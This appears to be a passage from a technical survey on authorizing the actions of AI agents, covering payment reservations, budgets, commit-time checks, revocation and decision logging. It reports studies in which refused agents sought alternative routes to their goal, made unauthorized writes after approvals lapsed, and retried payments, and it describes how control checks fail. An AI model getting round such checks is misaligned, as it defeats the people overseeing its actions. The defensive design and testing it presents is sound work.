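| Always done | Correct | Permits the payment during the review; the review then fails, but the money has gone |
| Always not done | Permits a change of bank details during the payment; both then take effect | Correct |

A builder can easily make the first mistake when adding a prerequisite to a history designed for separation of duty, where any entry used to mean "done". The authorizer also has to check the entry's state.

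While Dana's payment is pending, its entry blocks a change to V's bank details but doesn't yet justify telling V that the money is on its way. Likewise, a rule that allows a second payment only if the first one failed doesn't allow a retry while the first payment's outcome is unknown.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents in which a permitted call uses up its quota before the tool runs, but only a successful call produces a result that later calls can use.

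A denial based on permanent history entries stays correct, but the system may release a pending entry a minute after denying an action because of it. The authorizer should therefore describe such a denial as temporary.

### Why a timer cannot release a reservation

A builder may want to release reservations automatically after, say, ten minutes, so that a lost reply doesn't block anyone for long. With a bank that pays in an evening batch, this can go wrong as follows:

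| Time | Event |
| :- | :- |
| 09:00 | Authorizer reserves Dana's payment; the bank queues it, but its reply gets lost |
| 09:10 | Timer releases the reservation |
| 09:15 | Authorizer permits Dana's change to V's bank details |
| 18:00 | Bank makes the payment |

Zhu and Wang argue that, when the timer runs out, the company cannot tell whether the bank never received the instruction or its reply is late. Releasing the reservation is right in the first case and wrong in the second. A longer timer doesn't solve the problem, because the company still has to guess when it runs out.

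Asking the bank may not settle the matter either. The bank can truthfully report at 09:10 that it has no such payment, then receive the instruction at 09:20 because it was still in a network queue. Zhu and Wang therefore require signed proof that the receiver has not accepted the request and will refuse it if it arrives later. Without that proof, the reservation stays in place unless an administrator permanently writes it off.

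Timers are still useful for starting an inquiry or alerting a person. A deadline in the instruction can also help if the bank enforces it. If the bank will not execute the instruction after 09:05, its answer at 09:10 is final.

*AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorizing the actions of delegated agents, follows the same principle. If no response arrives, its recovery process may only look up the outcome or repeat the identical request under the same identifier. Repeating the request is safe only if the outside system recognises repeats.

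Moving to a framework that can resume interrupted work does not remove the problem. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) ran 336 histories with uncertain outcomes, half on LangGraph and half on Temporal, varying the schedule of events, the outside provider's guarantees and the application's recovery policy. The two frameworks produced the same checked outcome in all 168 matched pairs, so the differences in outcome came from the other three factors.

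Some systems let reservations on resource budgets expire. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a program that limits what agents spend on model and tool calls. Its reservations expire because a worker may disappear, so a running call has to keep renewing its reservation. The guarantee against overspending covers only calls that keep their reservations until they finish. That may be acceptable for model usage, where an overrun costs a little money, but it is a poor fit for a rule against fraud.

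### What a held reservation costs

Keeping a reservation when the payment's outcome is unknown can block work that the rule would allow. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day, 0.5% of the replies get lost, and each case takes half a working day to resolve. Five payments a day then have an unknown outcome, and on average 2.5 are unresolved at any time. If, in 1% of these cases, the person who made the payment tries to change that supplier's bank details before the case is resolved, the authorizer refuses one such change every 20 working days on average. If half of the uncertain payments failed, one wrongful refusal occurs every 40 working days. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that wrongful refusals can be rare when each reservation blocks very little.

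A broader rule can block much more work. In one set of tests, Sankar and colleagues used a policy that refuses a call if any earlier call is unresolved. Suppose the company applied this rule to each of the 20 people who share the payments. If five outcomes a day were unknown and each blocked one person's agent for half a day, the staff's agents would be unable to act for an eighth of their working time.

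### Several keys, and agents that block each other

A payment run for 40 suppliers needs 40 reservations. The authorizer should store all of them in one transaction or store none, because a partial set would block other work for a run that never starts. Agenra does this for calls with several effects. Each reservation still needs its own state, because individual payments can succeed or fail. If the bank pays 38 suppliers and rejects two, the system confirms 38 reservations and releases two.

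Two agents can also block each other. Suppose each of Dana's calls stores its reservation first and then checks for conflicts. The authorizer can no longer permit both calls, but each call may find the other's reservation and withdraw. Neither task then goes ahead, although the rule allows one of them. If both agents retry after the same delay, this can happen repeatedly. Checking and reserving in one step avoids the problem, because the first call to complete the step gets the reservation.

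A different kind of blocking occurs when agents reserve a budget in stages. Two agents share 10,000 euros, and each needs 7,000 for its task. Each first reserves 5,000, so neither can get the other 2,000 it needs. If both keep their reservations and wait, neither will finish. Taking keys in sorted order, which prevents deadlock between locks, doesn't help here because there is only one key. Each agent should reserve the full 7,000 at once, or release any unspent money when it cannot get the rest.

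### Retries that overload the authorizer or change form

If 40 agents are waiting for room in a team budget and each asks again every second, their retries alone would overload a single queue that handles 25 requests a second. If the messages that confirm and release reservations use the same queue, the retries delay them too, so the agents wait longer. Doubling the delay after each refusal, up to ten minutes, cuts each agent's retries over four hours from 14,400 to about 32. Varying the delay randomly keeps the agents from all asking at once. An even simpler approach is for the application to wait for a notice and involve the model only when something has changed.

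A model's own retries are harder to control. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran 10,152 agent trajectories with uncertain outcomes and found that agents often requested an equivalent action again. If the system issues a single-use permission for every request, the second request gets a new permission and the agent may pay twice.

The CapLease system keeps one record for each combination of user confirmation and action. A repeated request gets the existing record, and if a reply is lost, the system resumes the same reservation. When an agent delegates the action, the child agent draws on its parent's budget and gets no new allowance.

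This approach depends on recognising when two requests are equivalent. Zhou and Zhang point out that, after a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. For Dana's rule, the conflict key handles these changes because every payment to V has the same key, whatever its amount. But the key does not prevent a second payment to V, because the rule allows several payments in a cycle.

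### What to tell the refused agent

An agent needs to know whether waiting could help. The authorizer can distinguish these cases:

| Reason for the refusal | What to tell the agent | What it should do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Confirmed conflict | Dana has already paid V in this cycle | Hand the bank-details change to a colleague |
| Pending conflict | A payment to V is awaiting its result | Do other work until a notice arrives |
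| Unknown result of its own call | The earlier payment may have gone through | Not pay again by any route |
| Too little budget | 3,000 euros are available, and pending payments may free more | Wait or ask for a larger budget |

Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining denials helps agents. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks twice, once with bare denials and once with denials that named the violated rule and gave a hint. The explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which was not statistically significant.

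The hints helped when an agent could supply what was missing, for example by asking the customer for confirmation. Dana's agent cannot meet the rule that way, so its message has to name the colleague or team that can take over.

A refused agent may also try another way to reach its goal. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, GPT, Fable and Sonnet models mostly responded to a refusal by legitimately publishing to a different target for which they had separate authorization. An agent that cannot pay V by bank transfer might try a company card, so the card tool has to use the same conflict key.

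### Reserving part of a limit

For a spending limit, the authorizer reserves an amount. The company can keep two totals for each team, one for money spent and one for money reserved, and update them with a single conditional statement:

```
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 1000
WHERE team = 'accounts payable'
  AND spent + reserved + 1000 <= cap;
```

The database statement checks the remaining budget and deducts the call's amount in one operation, an atomic conditional decrement. If it changes a row, the authorizer stores the reservation in the same transaction and permits the call. If it changes no row, the remaining budget is too small. When two calls arrive together under PostgreSQL's default isolation level, the second waits for the first to finish and then checks the condition against the new totals.

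A confirmation moves the amount from `reserved` to `spent`, and a release subtracts it from `reserved`. Each update must happen in the same transaction that changes the entry's state, and only if the entry is still pending. Otherwise, a repeated failure message could subtract the amount twice and overstate how much of the limit remains.

Syed and Silaghi use the same test in Pollard. In 122 groups of concurrent calls on PostgreSQL that kept their reservations, none exceeded an exact limit. The guarantee also requires each call to cost exactly what it reserved. If a call reserves 1,000 and costs 1,200, the total can exceed the limit by 200. When the price is uncertain, the authorizer should reserve the highest possible amount and later return what the call didn't use.

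O'Neil's escrow method, published in 1986, extended this idea to totals that can go up as well as down. Under ordinary locking, a transaction that changes a shared total makes others wait until it finishes. With escrow, each transaction locks the total only long enough to set aside its amount. The database tracks the lowest and highest values that the pending transactions could produce.

Suppose a team has 10,000 euros left, with payments of 4,000 and 3,000 pending and a budget increase of 2,000 awaiting completion. The final balance could range from 3,000 euros, if both payments succeed and the increase fails, to 12,000 euros, if both payments fail and the increase succeeds. As with prohibitions and prerequisites, the authorizer counts a pending payment as done and a pending increase as not done, so it can safely permit a new payment of up to 3,000 euros. It has to refuse one of 3,500, even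 though that payment would fit if the pending 3,000 failed.

### Splitting a limit among agents

The company can also divide the 10,000 euros among five agents in advance and give each 2,000. Each agent's controller can then permit payments without contacting a shared database, and the total cannot exceed 10,000. But if an agent needs 3,000, its controller will refuse the payment, even if the other four agents have spent none of their 8,000.

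Zhu and Wang prove that controllers cannot safely share the remaining units when they cannot reach one another. Suppose one unit remains, two controllers lose contact, and each must approve a request whenever the unit appears free. Each approves if it alone receives a request. If both receive requests, neither can tell that the other has one too, so both approve and two actions use the same unit. To prevent this, someone has to assign the unit to one of them beforehand.

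Under Dana's supplier rule, the choice between changing V's details and paying V is made once per cycle and can't be split, so one authoritative record has to hold it.

### Agenra's charge without a refund

Agenra requires every effect of a call to have room in two permission lists, one for the user and one for the application. It deducts from both before the tool runs and never reverses the deductions, even if the tool fails. It therefore doesn't need to find out what happened when a reply is lost, but a call that clearly fails uses as much permission as one that succeeds. Under this policy, the rejected account number would still prevent Dana from correcting V's details.

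Shivakumar and colleagues contrast Agenra's approach with Dyad, an open-source app-building tool that refunds an agent's message quota when a message fails. A refund is reasonable when a message certainly failed, but Agenra's approach is safer for payments whose replies are lost.

Limits can also interact, so that widening one permission can block an action that was previously allowed. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete file B and one to delete file A, and the system tries them in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover both files. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again under the second.

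Agenra can check such changes before anyone installs them. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change may still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two breaks no workflow but allows a second email.

The proofs assume that calls run one at a time. The software enforces this with a lock that it holds until it has processed the tool's result, so a slow tool delays every other call in the same instance. The software also keeps separate records for each task, so if Dana starts two tasks, each has its own quota. Agenra's proofs do not cover a limit across both.

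### Keeping a delegated budget constant

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with budgets that agents pass on to other agents, some of which may crash or lose contact. Their example starts with a budget for two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the controller treats A as failed and gives A's share of the budget to B. B pays again, and then A's payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments on a budget for two, although the original allocation was correct.

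The protocol prevents this by assigning every unit of the budget to exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued

After A's reply is lost, one unit is spent and one is uncertain. None is available, so the system refuses B's second payment. The forfeited category holds units that an administrator has written off because nobody could establish what happened to them.

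A budget moves through the protocol like this:

1. The parent agent's store removes an amount from its available balance and marks it as in transit. Neither side can spend it until the child's store accepts it or the system rules out acceptance and cancels the transfer.
2. Before an action, the child's store reserves the most that the action could cost.
3. Just before sending, it moves this amount to uncertain and signs a permit for the action.
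4. A gateway in front of the outside service checks the permit and accepts each action at most once.
5. A signed receipt moves the actual cost to spent and returns the remainder. Proof that nothing happened and nothing can happen later returns the whole amount.

If two workers report to the same reviewing agent, the reviewer cannot simply add up their balances, because both reports might include the same units. The protocol lets the reviewer combine budgets only if they share no units, and it removes the original budgets in the same step.

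Zhu and Wang first checked the payment and recovery rules exhaustively on a small model with two budget units and two actors, and found no violation in 16,592 distinct states. When they changed the model to refund money after a timeout, the checker found an unsafe refund within a few steps.

They also built a prototype with two processes and separate SQLite databases. It passed all ten test scenarios, which included nine forced crashes. An independent checker detected the overspending in a version that issued refunds after timeouts. On one machine, median response times ranged from 9.7 to 12.0 ms across the scenarios.

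The tests used scripted events instead of language models, and the prototype did not combine budgets or transfer them between databases. Evidence for those parts comes from the proofs and, for combining budgets, a second small model. The protection against overspending also requires a gateway that agents cannot bypass, enforces the maximum cost and can later report what happened. If a service issues receipts but cannot answer inquiries, the protocol still prevents reuse of money whose status is uncertain, but some of that money may stay locked forever.

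## Keeping a permit valid until the action takes effect

Combining the check and the history entry into one step stops the authorizer from permitting both of Dana's calls, but it doesn't close the gap between decision and effect. Someone can still revoke Dana's authority or an approval while the payment waits for the bank's evening batch. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) likewise distinguishes permission (whether the rules allow a request) from execution (the change of state itself).

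How far the company can close this gap depends on what the bank, mail server or cloud service offers its callers.

### What the outside system offers

| What the outside system offers | What the company can do | What can still go wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A shared transaction with the history record | Check, record and act in one step | Facts stored elsewhere can change |
| A write that succeeds only if a version number still matches | Send the version that the decision relied on | An approval can end while the version stays the same |
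| An idempotency key, which lets it recognise repeated requests | Store the permit and the request together, then send the request until an answer arrives | A revocation can come after the company has stored the request |
| Only a way to reverse a finished action | Act first and reverse the action if the permit turns out to be invalid | Others may already have seen or used the result |

The options are listed from strongest to weakest. A change to V's bank details can use the first option if the supplier register is in the same database as the history. The transaction locks the rows for Dana's authority and the conflict key, checks both, and updates the register. Dana's authority can then be withdrawn only before the transaction locks those rows or after it ends.

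If the register is a separate cloud service, it may support conditional writes, which include the version check in the update itself. The update then fails if a colleague has edited the register since the agent read it.

A bank is more likely to offer the third option. The company writes the permit and the payment instruction in one transaction, with the instruction going into an outbox, a table of messages waiting to be sent. A background process then sends each message and, if no reply arrives, resends it with the same idempotency key.

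### Where authorization becomes final in AID-Guard

*AID-Guard* defines two contracts that specify what it needs from an outside provider. Under both, the system checks the user's approval when it accepts a request, when it issues a single-use token for the action, and when the component holding the provider's password claims that token. The system then sends the stored request, so a compromised agent cannot change the recipient after approval.

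The contracts differ in when authorization becomes final:

- **Atomic contract:** one transaction uses up the token, changes the provider's data and records the outcome. Authorization becomes final when that transaction commits, which is also when the action takes effect.
- **Controlled-idempotent contract:** one transaction rechecks the approval, uses up the token and stores the request in an outbox. Authorization becomes final at that point, before the provider has received anything. The provider ties the idempotency key to the exact request, returns the earlier result for an identical repeat, and rejects a different request under the same key.

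Suppose the company stores Dana's payment in the outbox at 09:00:00, the finance director withdraws Dana's authority at 09:00:05, and the message goes out at 09:00:10. Under the second contract, the payment still goes ahead, because the withdrawal stops only later requests. If the company cannot reach the bank for three hours, the bank will act on a three-hour-old permission unless the instruction carries a deadline that the bank enforces.

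Some providers meet neither contract. *AID-Guard* can still send them requests, but if a reply is lost, it does not retry or issue a replacement. It issues a replacement only if the provider can permanently cancel the first attempt, reliably report its final state, and keep a record of that state long enough.

*AID-Guard* tested these conditions on Stripe, a payment company, and Resend, an email service. All 210 trials of the Stripe contract gave the expected outcome. In 30 further trials, a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment overlapped. The cancellation won every time, so the trials don't show what happens when the confirmation wins. Resend stores idempotency keys for 24 hours, so it doesn't protect against duplicates sent after that.

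The system also blocked all 44 attacks that the researchers submitted directly, as a fully compromised agent would, and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. Without protection, all the attacks succeeded.

However, models completed fewer harmless tasks when each approval covered one exact call and one use. Out of 48 tasks, DeepSeek's completions fell from 41 to 20 and Qwen's from 42 to 25. In 38 cases, the protected agent failed and the unprotected one succeeded. In 33 of those, the protected agent had called an approved tool with arguments that did not match the approval. A separate run compared these approvals with ones that allowed a range of arguments and three uses. The broader approvals raised completions from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, and no attack succeeded in that run.

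The unoptimised prototype was also slow: a successful call took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without the protection. Repeated checks and writes to disk caused most of the delay.

### Commit-time authorization

A conditional write protects only the data whose version it checks. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment and then loses its only approval. The files and the target have not changed, so a version check passes and the deployment goes ahead without permission.

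Commit-time authorization closes this gap by requiring a complete justification when the effect becomes permanent. A justification can have five parts:

1. A live grant that names the exact effect.
2. The facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of an invoice, which must still be true.
3. Any earlier steps that had to finish first.
4. A match between the request and the effect that the grant names.
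5. A route that is still open, such as a branch of the agent's work that nobody has cancelled.

The first and fourth are always necessary, and the policy determines which of the others apply. All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose one manager approves a payment when the invoice is at version 7. The invoice then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves that version but later withdraws the approval. A system that checks the parts separately finds that the first manager's approval is still live and that the second manager's approval was for the current version, so it pays even though no live approval covers version 8. If a third manager has approved version 8, that approval is enough on its own.

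Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, checks for a complete justification before the write, but this check is provisional. The service that performs the write, called the sink, has to repeat the check in the same operation as the write.

Keeping a permit valid is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. The approval service issues a grant for one exact effect, and the data service uses up the grant as it writes. The grant works once and expires after a set time, but an unused grant remains valid until then even if the approval is revoked. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks within 1 ms of the true time, the write can happen up to 10.002 seconds after the approval service issued the grant. A company that needs immediate revocation would need grants it can cancel or a commit that both services take part in.

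In one experiment, five models prepared a change to a ticket, and the approval then changed while the ticket stayed at version 7. Each combination below ran 15 times with the same result every time:

| What happens to the approval | Version check only | Caller rechecks both services | CommitGate with a single-use grant |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ends before the final check | Unauthorized write | Refused | Refused |
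| Ends just after the final check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Refused |
| Another valid approval replaces it | Authorized write | Authorized write | Authorized write |

CommitGate added less than 1 ms on average to a path of about 50 ms, compared with a simpler authorizer that enforced the same policy.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes on their own. Each model had 36 runs in which an owner withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact without notifying the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized write in 25 runs and Gemma in 34. When the agents received a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Gemma in ten. Qwen still made 15 unauthorized writes, 12 of them because it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Notices are worth sending, but they cannot replace the check at the sink.

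The protected runs had no unauthorized writes, partly because the sink and the scoring applied the same rule. The result shows that the check works as specified, but not that the policy lists every fact that matters.

Results for a similar mechanism suggest how much that list matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a check that binds the action to the current authority, policy and approval. In Shu's own test, the check blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. It let through 25% of the 2,560 attacks in an outside suite, because the suite also tested conditions that the check did not cover. Shu's reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's design let through 44.5%, although Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink.

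### Holding outside facts still during a commit

He and Yu take a broader view of what has to stay valid. An agent's proposal can depend on anything it read, including facts that have nothing to do with its permissions. Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order 40 units from a supplier. It has read that 20 units are already on order, that the limit is 100, and that the supplier's safety certificate is valid. The protocol then works like this:

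1. Trusted software records every value that the agent reads.
2. The agent proposes the order. The software works out the exact database change, lists the outside facts that need protection, and seals everything so that nobody can alter it.
3. The commit gate locks the local records, including the order total and the limit. These locks are the guards, and the gate takes all of them before it reads any protected data.
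4. The certificate's issuer signs a grant for this sealed order, promising that the certificate's status will not change before the database commits.
5. The gate checks the current values.
6. The database stores the order, a receipt and an outbox message in one transaction.
7. The message tells the issuer that the order has gone through, and the issuer is then free to revoke the certificate.

The strict guarantee requires every value in step 5 to be the same as when the agent read it. If the total on order has risen from 20 to 21, the gate rejects the order even though it would keep the total well below the limit.

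The weaker guarantee accepts changed values if the order still satisfies a rule that checks all of them together. Suppose an order is for 40, the total already on order has risen from 20 to 45, and someone has cut the limit to 80. The order would pass if each change were checked separately, because 40 + 45 is within the old limit and 40 + 20 is within the new one. But the gate must refuse it, because 40 + 45 is 85, which exceeds the new limit. He and Yu use an order of 60 in their version of the example and wrongly count 60 + 45 as within a limit of 80, so their test is no evidence for the weaker guarantee.

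When outside facts changed in 20% of transactions, the strict version committed 80.1% of the orders and the weaker version 92.8%. The weaker version cannot show that the agent would have made the same choice with the new values. The agent might have picked another supplier. This uncertainty seems acceptable for a purchase within a fixed limit, but less so when the agent's reasoning is the main justification for the action.

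Under the grant in step 4, the issuer must delay a revocation until it receives either the receipt or proof that the order can no longer commit. Many outside bodies would probably refuse such terms. He and Yu's alternatives include a transaction that the issuer joins, and a certificate with a guaranteed period of validity combined with a proven upper limit on how long the commit takes. An ordinary expiry date does not meet the requirements of the certificate option.

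The protection also ends when the database commits, before the order goes to the supplier through the outbox. For Dana's payment, the protocol would cover the decision to send the instruction, but not the hours the instruction spends in the bank's queue.

### Delaying effects, and trying to reverse them

Another approach is to postpone actions that nobody can reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the reservations immediately, because they can be cancelled later, possibly for a fee. It holds the email back and tells the agent only that the message is in a queue. It can also delay changes to local files.

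When all the agent's calls have returned, Atomix closes the transaction to further actions. It then waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, and releases the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with a system that acts at once and compensates afterwards. Of 500 emails that should not have gone out, the compensating system sent 400 and Atomix sent none. Both delivered all 500 valid emails. But when the researchers labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix sent 300 of the invalid emails. Its safety therefore depends on developers labelling tools correctly by hand.

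Holding actions back doesn't make them atomic. If a transaction contains a payment and an email, Atomix releases one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone through. Preventing this would take a commit protocol that both outside services support.

Compensation also can't take back information that an action has revealed. Cancelling the hotel room makes it available again, but the hotel has already seen the guest's name and travel dates. Similarly, once a sub-agent has read Bank B's file, compensation can't undo the disclosure. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* makes the general point that reversing a change later does not erase the fact that it occurred. Santos-Grueiro excludes information already disclosed from the guarantee of commit-time authorization.

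Atomix cannot usefully delay such a read, because the agent needs the file's contents to continue. The authorizer therefore has to check the read before it happens.

Delaying an action also gives its approval more time to lapse. Santos-Grueiro tested this by running Atomix with and without an authority check in the final write. With only Atomix's own checks and a version check, all ten attempted publications succeeded, including six without a valid approval. With the authority check, only the four authorized publications succeeded.

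### Human approval as a long gap

A person may take hours to approve a call, which leaves far more time for something to change than a slow network does. Suppose Dana's payment to V needs a manager's approval, and the company has not reserved the payment in the meantime:

| Time | Event |
| :- | :- |
| 10:00 | The authorizer finds no conflict and sends the payment to a manager |
| 11:00 | Dana's other agent asks to change V's bank details; the authorizer finds no payment and permits the change |
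| 15:00 | The manager approves the payment |

If the system now sends the payment because the authorizer found no conflict at 10:00, it breaks the rule. The authorizer has to check the history again at 15:00 and store the payment in the same step. This time it finds the change and denies the payment. The company could instead reserve the payment at 10:00, but the reservation would block the change to V's details until the manager decides.

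Fernandez gives the formal version of this argument. In the model behind the atomic decision boundary theorem, an authorizer can permit a request, refuse it, or escalate it to a supervisor. The system's state can keep changing while an escalated request waits, and if the supervisor approves, the action runs in the new state. By a corollary of the theorem, escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the system re-evaluates the request and performs the action in one step. The proof applies the theorem's sequence of events to the supervisor, who checks the request just before the state changes, after which the action runs anyway.

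LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, both widely used, skip this second check and run an approved call without rereading the approval or the outside data. Santos-Grueiro ran 25 LangChain tasks in which an owner was due to change something while a call awaited approval. In the 23 runs that reached that point, LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without authority. With a check at the sink, the system refused all 28 in the matching runs. Better instructions to the model would not have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

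One objection to strict rechecks is that some approvals are meant to last. A manager who approves V's monthly rent for a year does not want to approve it again whenever someone edits V's phone number, and a user who selects "always allow" has asked not to be prompted again. Strict rechecks can also block valid actions. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field that nobody had read led to three or four refusals per model. Shu found that an early version of the boundary check refused too much because it treated a reissued authorization as new, even when it granted the same authority.

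The objection is right about what the recheck should cover, but a recheck is still needed because a standing approval can end and has limits. Santos-Grueiro handles "always allow" by having the approval service confirm that each action falls within the recorded scope. For the rent, the company could record the supplier, the account number, the maximum amount and the end date. The payment would then go back to the manager for approval if the account number changed, but not if a phone number did.

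### Revoking permission while calls are in flight

At 14:00 the finance director withdraws Dana's authority to pay suppliers, and Dana's payment to V is still in the bank's queue. Stopping the agent at this point does not stop the payment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signals of a successful shutdown can all be misleading:

| Signal | What may still be active |
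| :- | :- |
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | Work that it has already passed to another service |
| The agent's process has ended | Queued messages and scheduled jobs |
| The issuer has revoked the agent's access token | Other tokens derived from it, and operations that no longer check it |

Their protocol first marks Dana's current authority as retired in a central ledger, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then installs a fence at the point where it accepts actions, which rejects any that arrive later under the old authority. The services also account for every message in transit between them. Otherwise, two services could each report an empty queue while a message was still travelling from one to the other.

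A service may still carry out an action that it accepted before its fence, even if the action arrived after the ledger entry. If the bank counts a queued payment as accepted, the fence won't stop V's payment, and the company would have to cancel it separately. Before promising the finance director that a withdrawal takes effect at once, a company should find out at what point its bank counts a payment as accepted.

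Revoking Dana's authority should not stop other people's work either. If one payment agent serves both Dana and a colleague, the colleague's payments can continue. One of Dana's jobs may continue only if it switches explicitly to another authority that is sufficient on its own. The supplier rule then applies to the history of the person whose authority the job now uses. If that person is the colleague, the authorizer would have to check the payment again under the colleague's conflict key, since the colleague may have changed V's bank details.

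The protocol reports the old authority as finished, still active, or unknown. Zhu and Wang tested it on 17 scripted cases without real providers, and all had the expected result. Late actions still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that only updated the ledger. The runs that also installed a fence rejected them, including after a restart.

These tests support the order of the steps, but they provide little evidence about how many real services can install such a fence. If a service offers no fence, no reliable status query, no expiry and no final receipt, the protocol can never confirm that the old authority is finished there. The company can still stop new calls to that service, but it has to assume that calls already sent may still take effect.

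## Writing the decision and the history in one transaction

Locks, version checks and reservations work only if earlier decisions are already in the history when the next one is made. Many systems log their decisions in the background, after they have replied. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the policy engine Open Policy Agent holds its decision records in memory, uploads them periodically, and drops the oldest when the buffer is full.

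A log like this cannot serve as Dana's history. Suppose the authorizer uploads its records every ten seconds. It permits a payment to V at 0 seconds, and a request to change V's bank details arrives at 3 seconds. The payment is not in the log yet, so the authorizer permits the change. The gap between checking an action and recording it has grown from 40 ms to as much as ten seconds.

A crash before the upload would lose the payment altogether. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that any system takes this risk if it replies before its record is in durable storage. A database setting can cause the same problem. PostgreSQL normally reports a commit only after writing it to disk, but with asynchronous commit it reports earlier. Shaw turned on asynchronous commit and killed the database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a caller had already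 received, for a total of seven. With the normal setting, five such runs lost none.

### A schema and its transaction

Three tables are enough for Dana's rule. The first holds one row to lock for each conflict key, the second holds the decision log, and the third holds the history.

```
CREATE TABLE conflict_keys (
    conflict_key   text PRIMARY KEY,
    last_seq       bigint NOT NULL DEFAULT 0
);
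CREATE TABLE decisions (
    request_id     text PRIMARY KEY,
    request_hash   text NOT NULL,
    conflict_key   text NOT NULL REFERENCES conflict_keys,
    seq            bigint NOT NULL,
    policy_version text NOT NULL,
    facts_read     jsonb NOT NULL,
    decision       text NOT NULL,
    UNIQUE (conflict_key, seq)
);
CREATE TABLE history (
    request_id     text PRIMARY KEY REFERENCES decisions,
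    conflict_key   text NOT NULL REFERENCES conflict_keys,
    duty           text NOT NULL,
    state          text NOT NULL      -- reserved, confirmed, ...
);
```

Dana's payment, with the request identifier `r-80`, then goes through this transaction at PostgreSQL's default isolation level:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO conflict_keys (conflict_key)
VALUES ('Dana/V/2026-12') ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;

SELECT last_seq FROM conflict_keys             -- 1. take the lock
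WHERE conflict_key = 'Dana/V/2026-12' FOR UPDATE;

SELECT request_hash, decision FROM decisions   -- 2. decided before?
WHERE request_id = 'r-80';

SELECT request_id, duty, state FROM history    -- 3. read the facts
WHERE conflict_key = 'Dana/V/2026-12' AND state <> 'released';

-- The authorizer applies the rule, finds no conflict and permits.

INSERT INTO decisions VALUES                   -- 4. store the decision
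  ('r-80', 'a41f', 'Dana/V/2026-12', 1, 'v12', '[]', 'permit');
INSERT INTO history VALUES                     -- 5. only after a permit
  ('r-80', 'Dana/V/2026-12', 'pay', 'reserved');
UPDATE conflict_keys SET last_seq = 1
WHERE conflict_key = 'Dana/V/2026-12';
COMMIT;                                        -- 6. reply only after this
```

If a request to change V's details arrives in the meantime, it waits at step 1, and then the authorizer denies it. The authorizer stores the denial as decision number 2 for the key, without a history entry. If steps 4 and 5 were separate transactions, a crash between them could leave a permit that is not taken into account in later decisions.

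The `facts_read` column copies facts from the history because the payment's state will later change from reserved to confirmed or released, and the history will then no longer show what the authorizer read when it denied the change. With this copy and the policy version, a reviewer can apply the rule again. Peng's system likewise records the values that the policy read, along with the decision and its effect. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorizer for agents that stores only a hash of the state. A hash takes less space and can verify a saved copy of the state, but the state cannot be recovered from the hash alone.

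*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log, which includes the agent's task and any personal data it retrieved, is a high-value target. Dana's rule needs only identifiers, duties and states, so the log can leave out the prompt and the account number. Hashing the sensitive fields gives limited protection, because anyone with a list of the company's suppliers can hash every name and see which one matches.

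### Who should own the history

In the schema above, the authorizer keeps the history. The application that carries out the action could keep it instead, or the authorizer could derive it from a general log or a provenance store, which records how data was produced.

| Owner | What one transaction can cover | Main difficulty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Authorizer | The check, the decision and the history entry | The application may need the same data |
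| Application | All of these, plus changes to the application's own data | Every application must coordinate its checks correctly |
| Log or provenance store | Often only the log entry | The entry may arrive after the next decision |

Decat argues that the authorizer should update the history. If the application or a logging system did it, a single transaction would have to cover that system's code as well as the authorizer's, possibly on different machines. Policy-based access control is meant to keep the two sets of code separate. When the authorizer does the update, the policy can also state the update explicitly. Decat acknowledges that a video service may need its viewers' histories for other purposes, such as recommending films, and suggests copying such data into the access control system.

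When an action changes the application's own database, there is a stronger case for having the application authorize it than for using a separate authorizer. Peng's system evaluates the rule in the same database session that performs the action, so the decision, the effect, the request identifier and the record commit together. An authorizer with a separate database has to record a change to V's details before the supplier register makes it. Peng also keeps the rules in separate policy text, which answers part of Decat's objection. However, the application's developers must correctly declare everything each operation reads and writes.

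Dividing the work without a shared transaction is worse than either choice. Fernandez describes adding history to Open Policy Agent by keeping counters in an outside store and sending the current values with each request. This leaves the same gap as the Cedar setup in Peng's tests.

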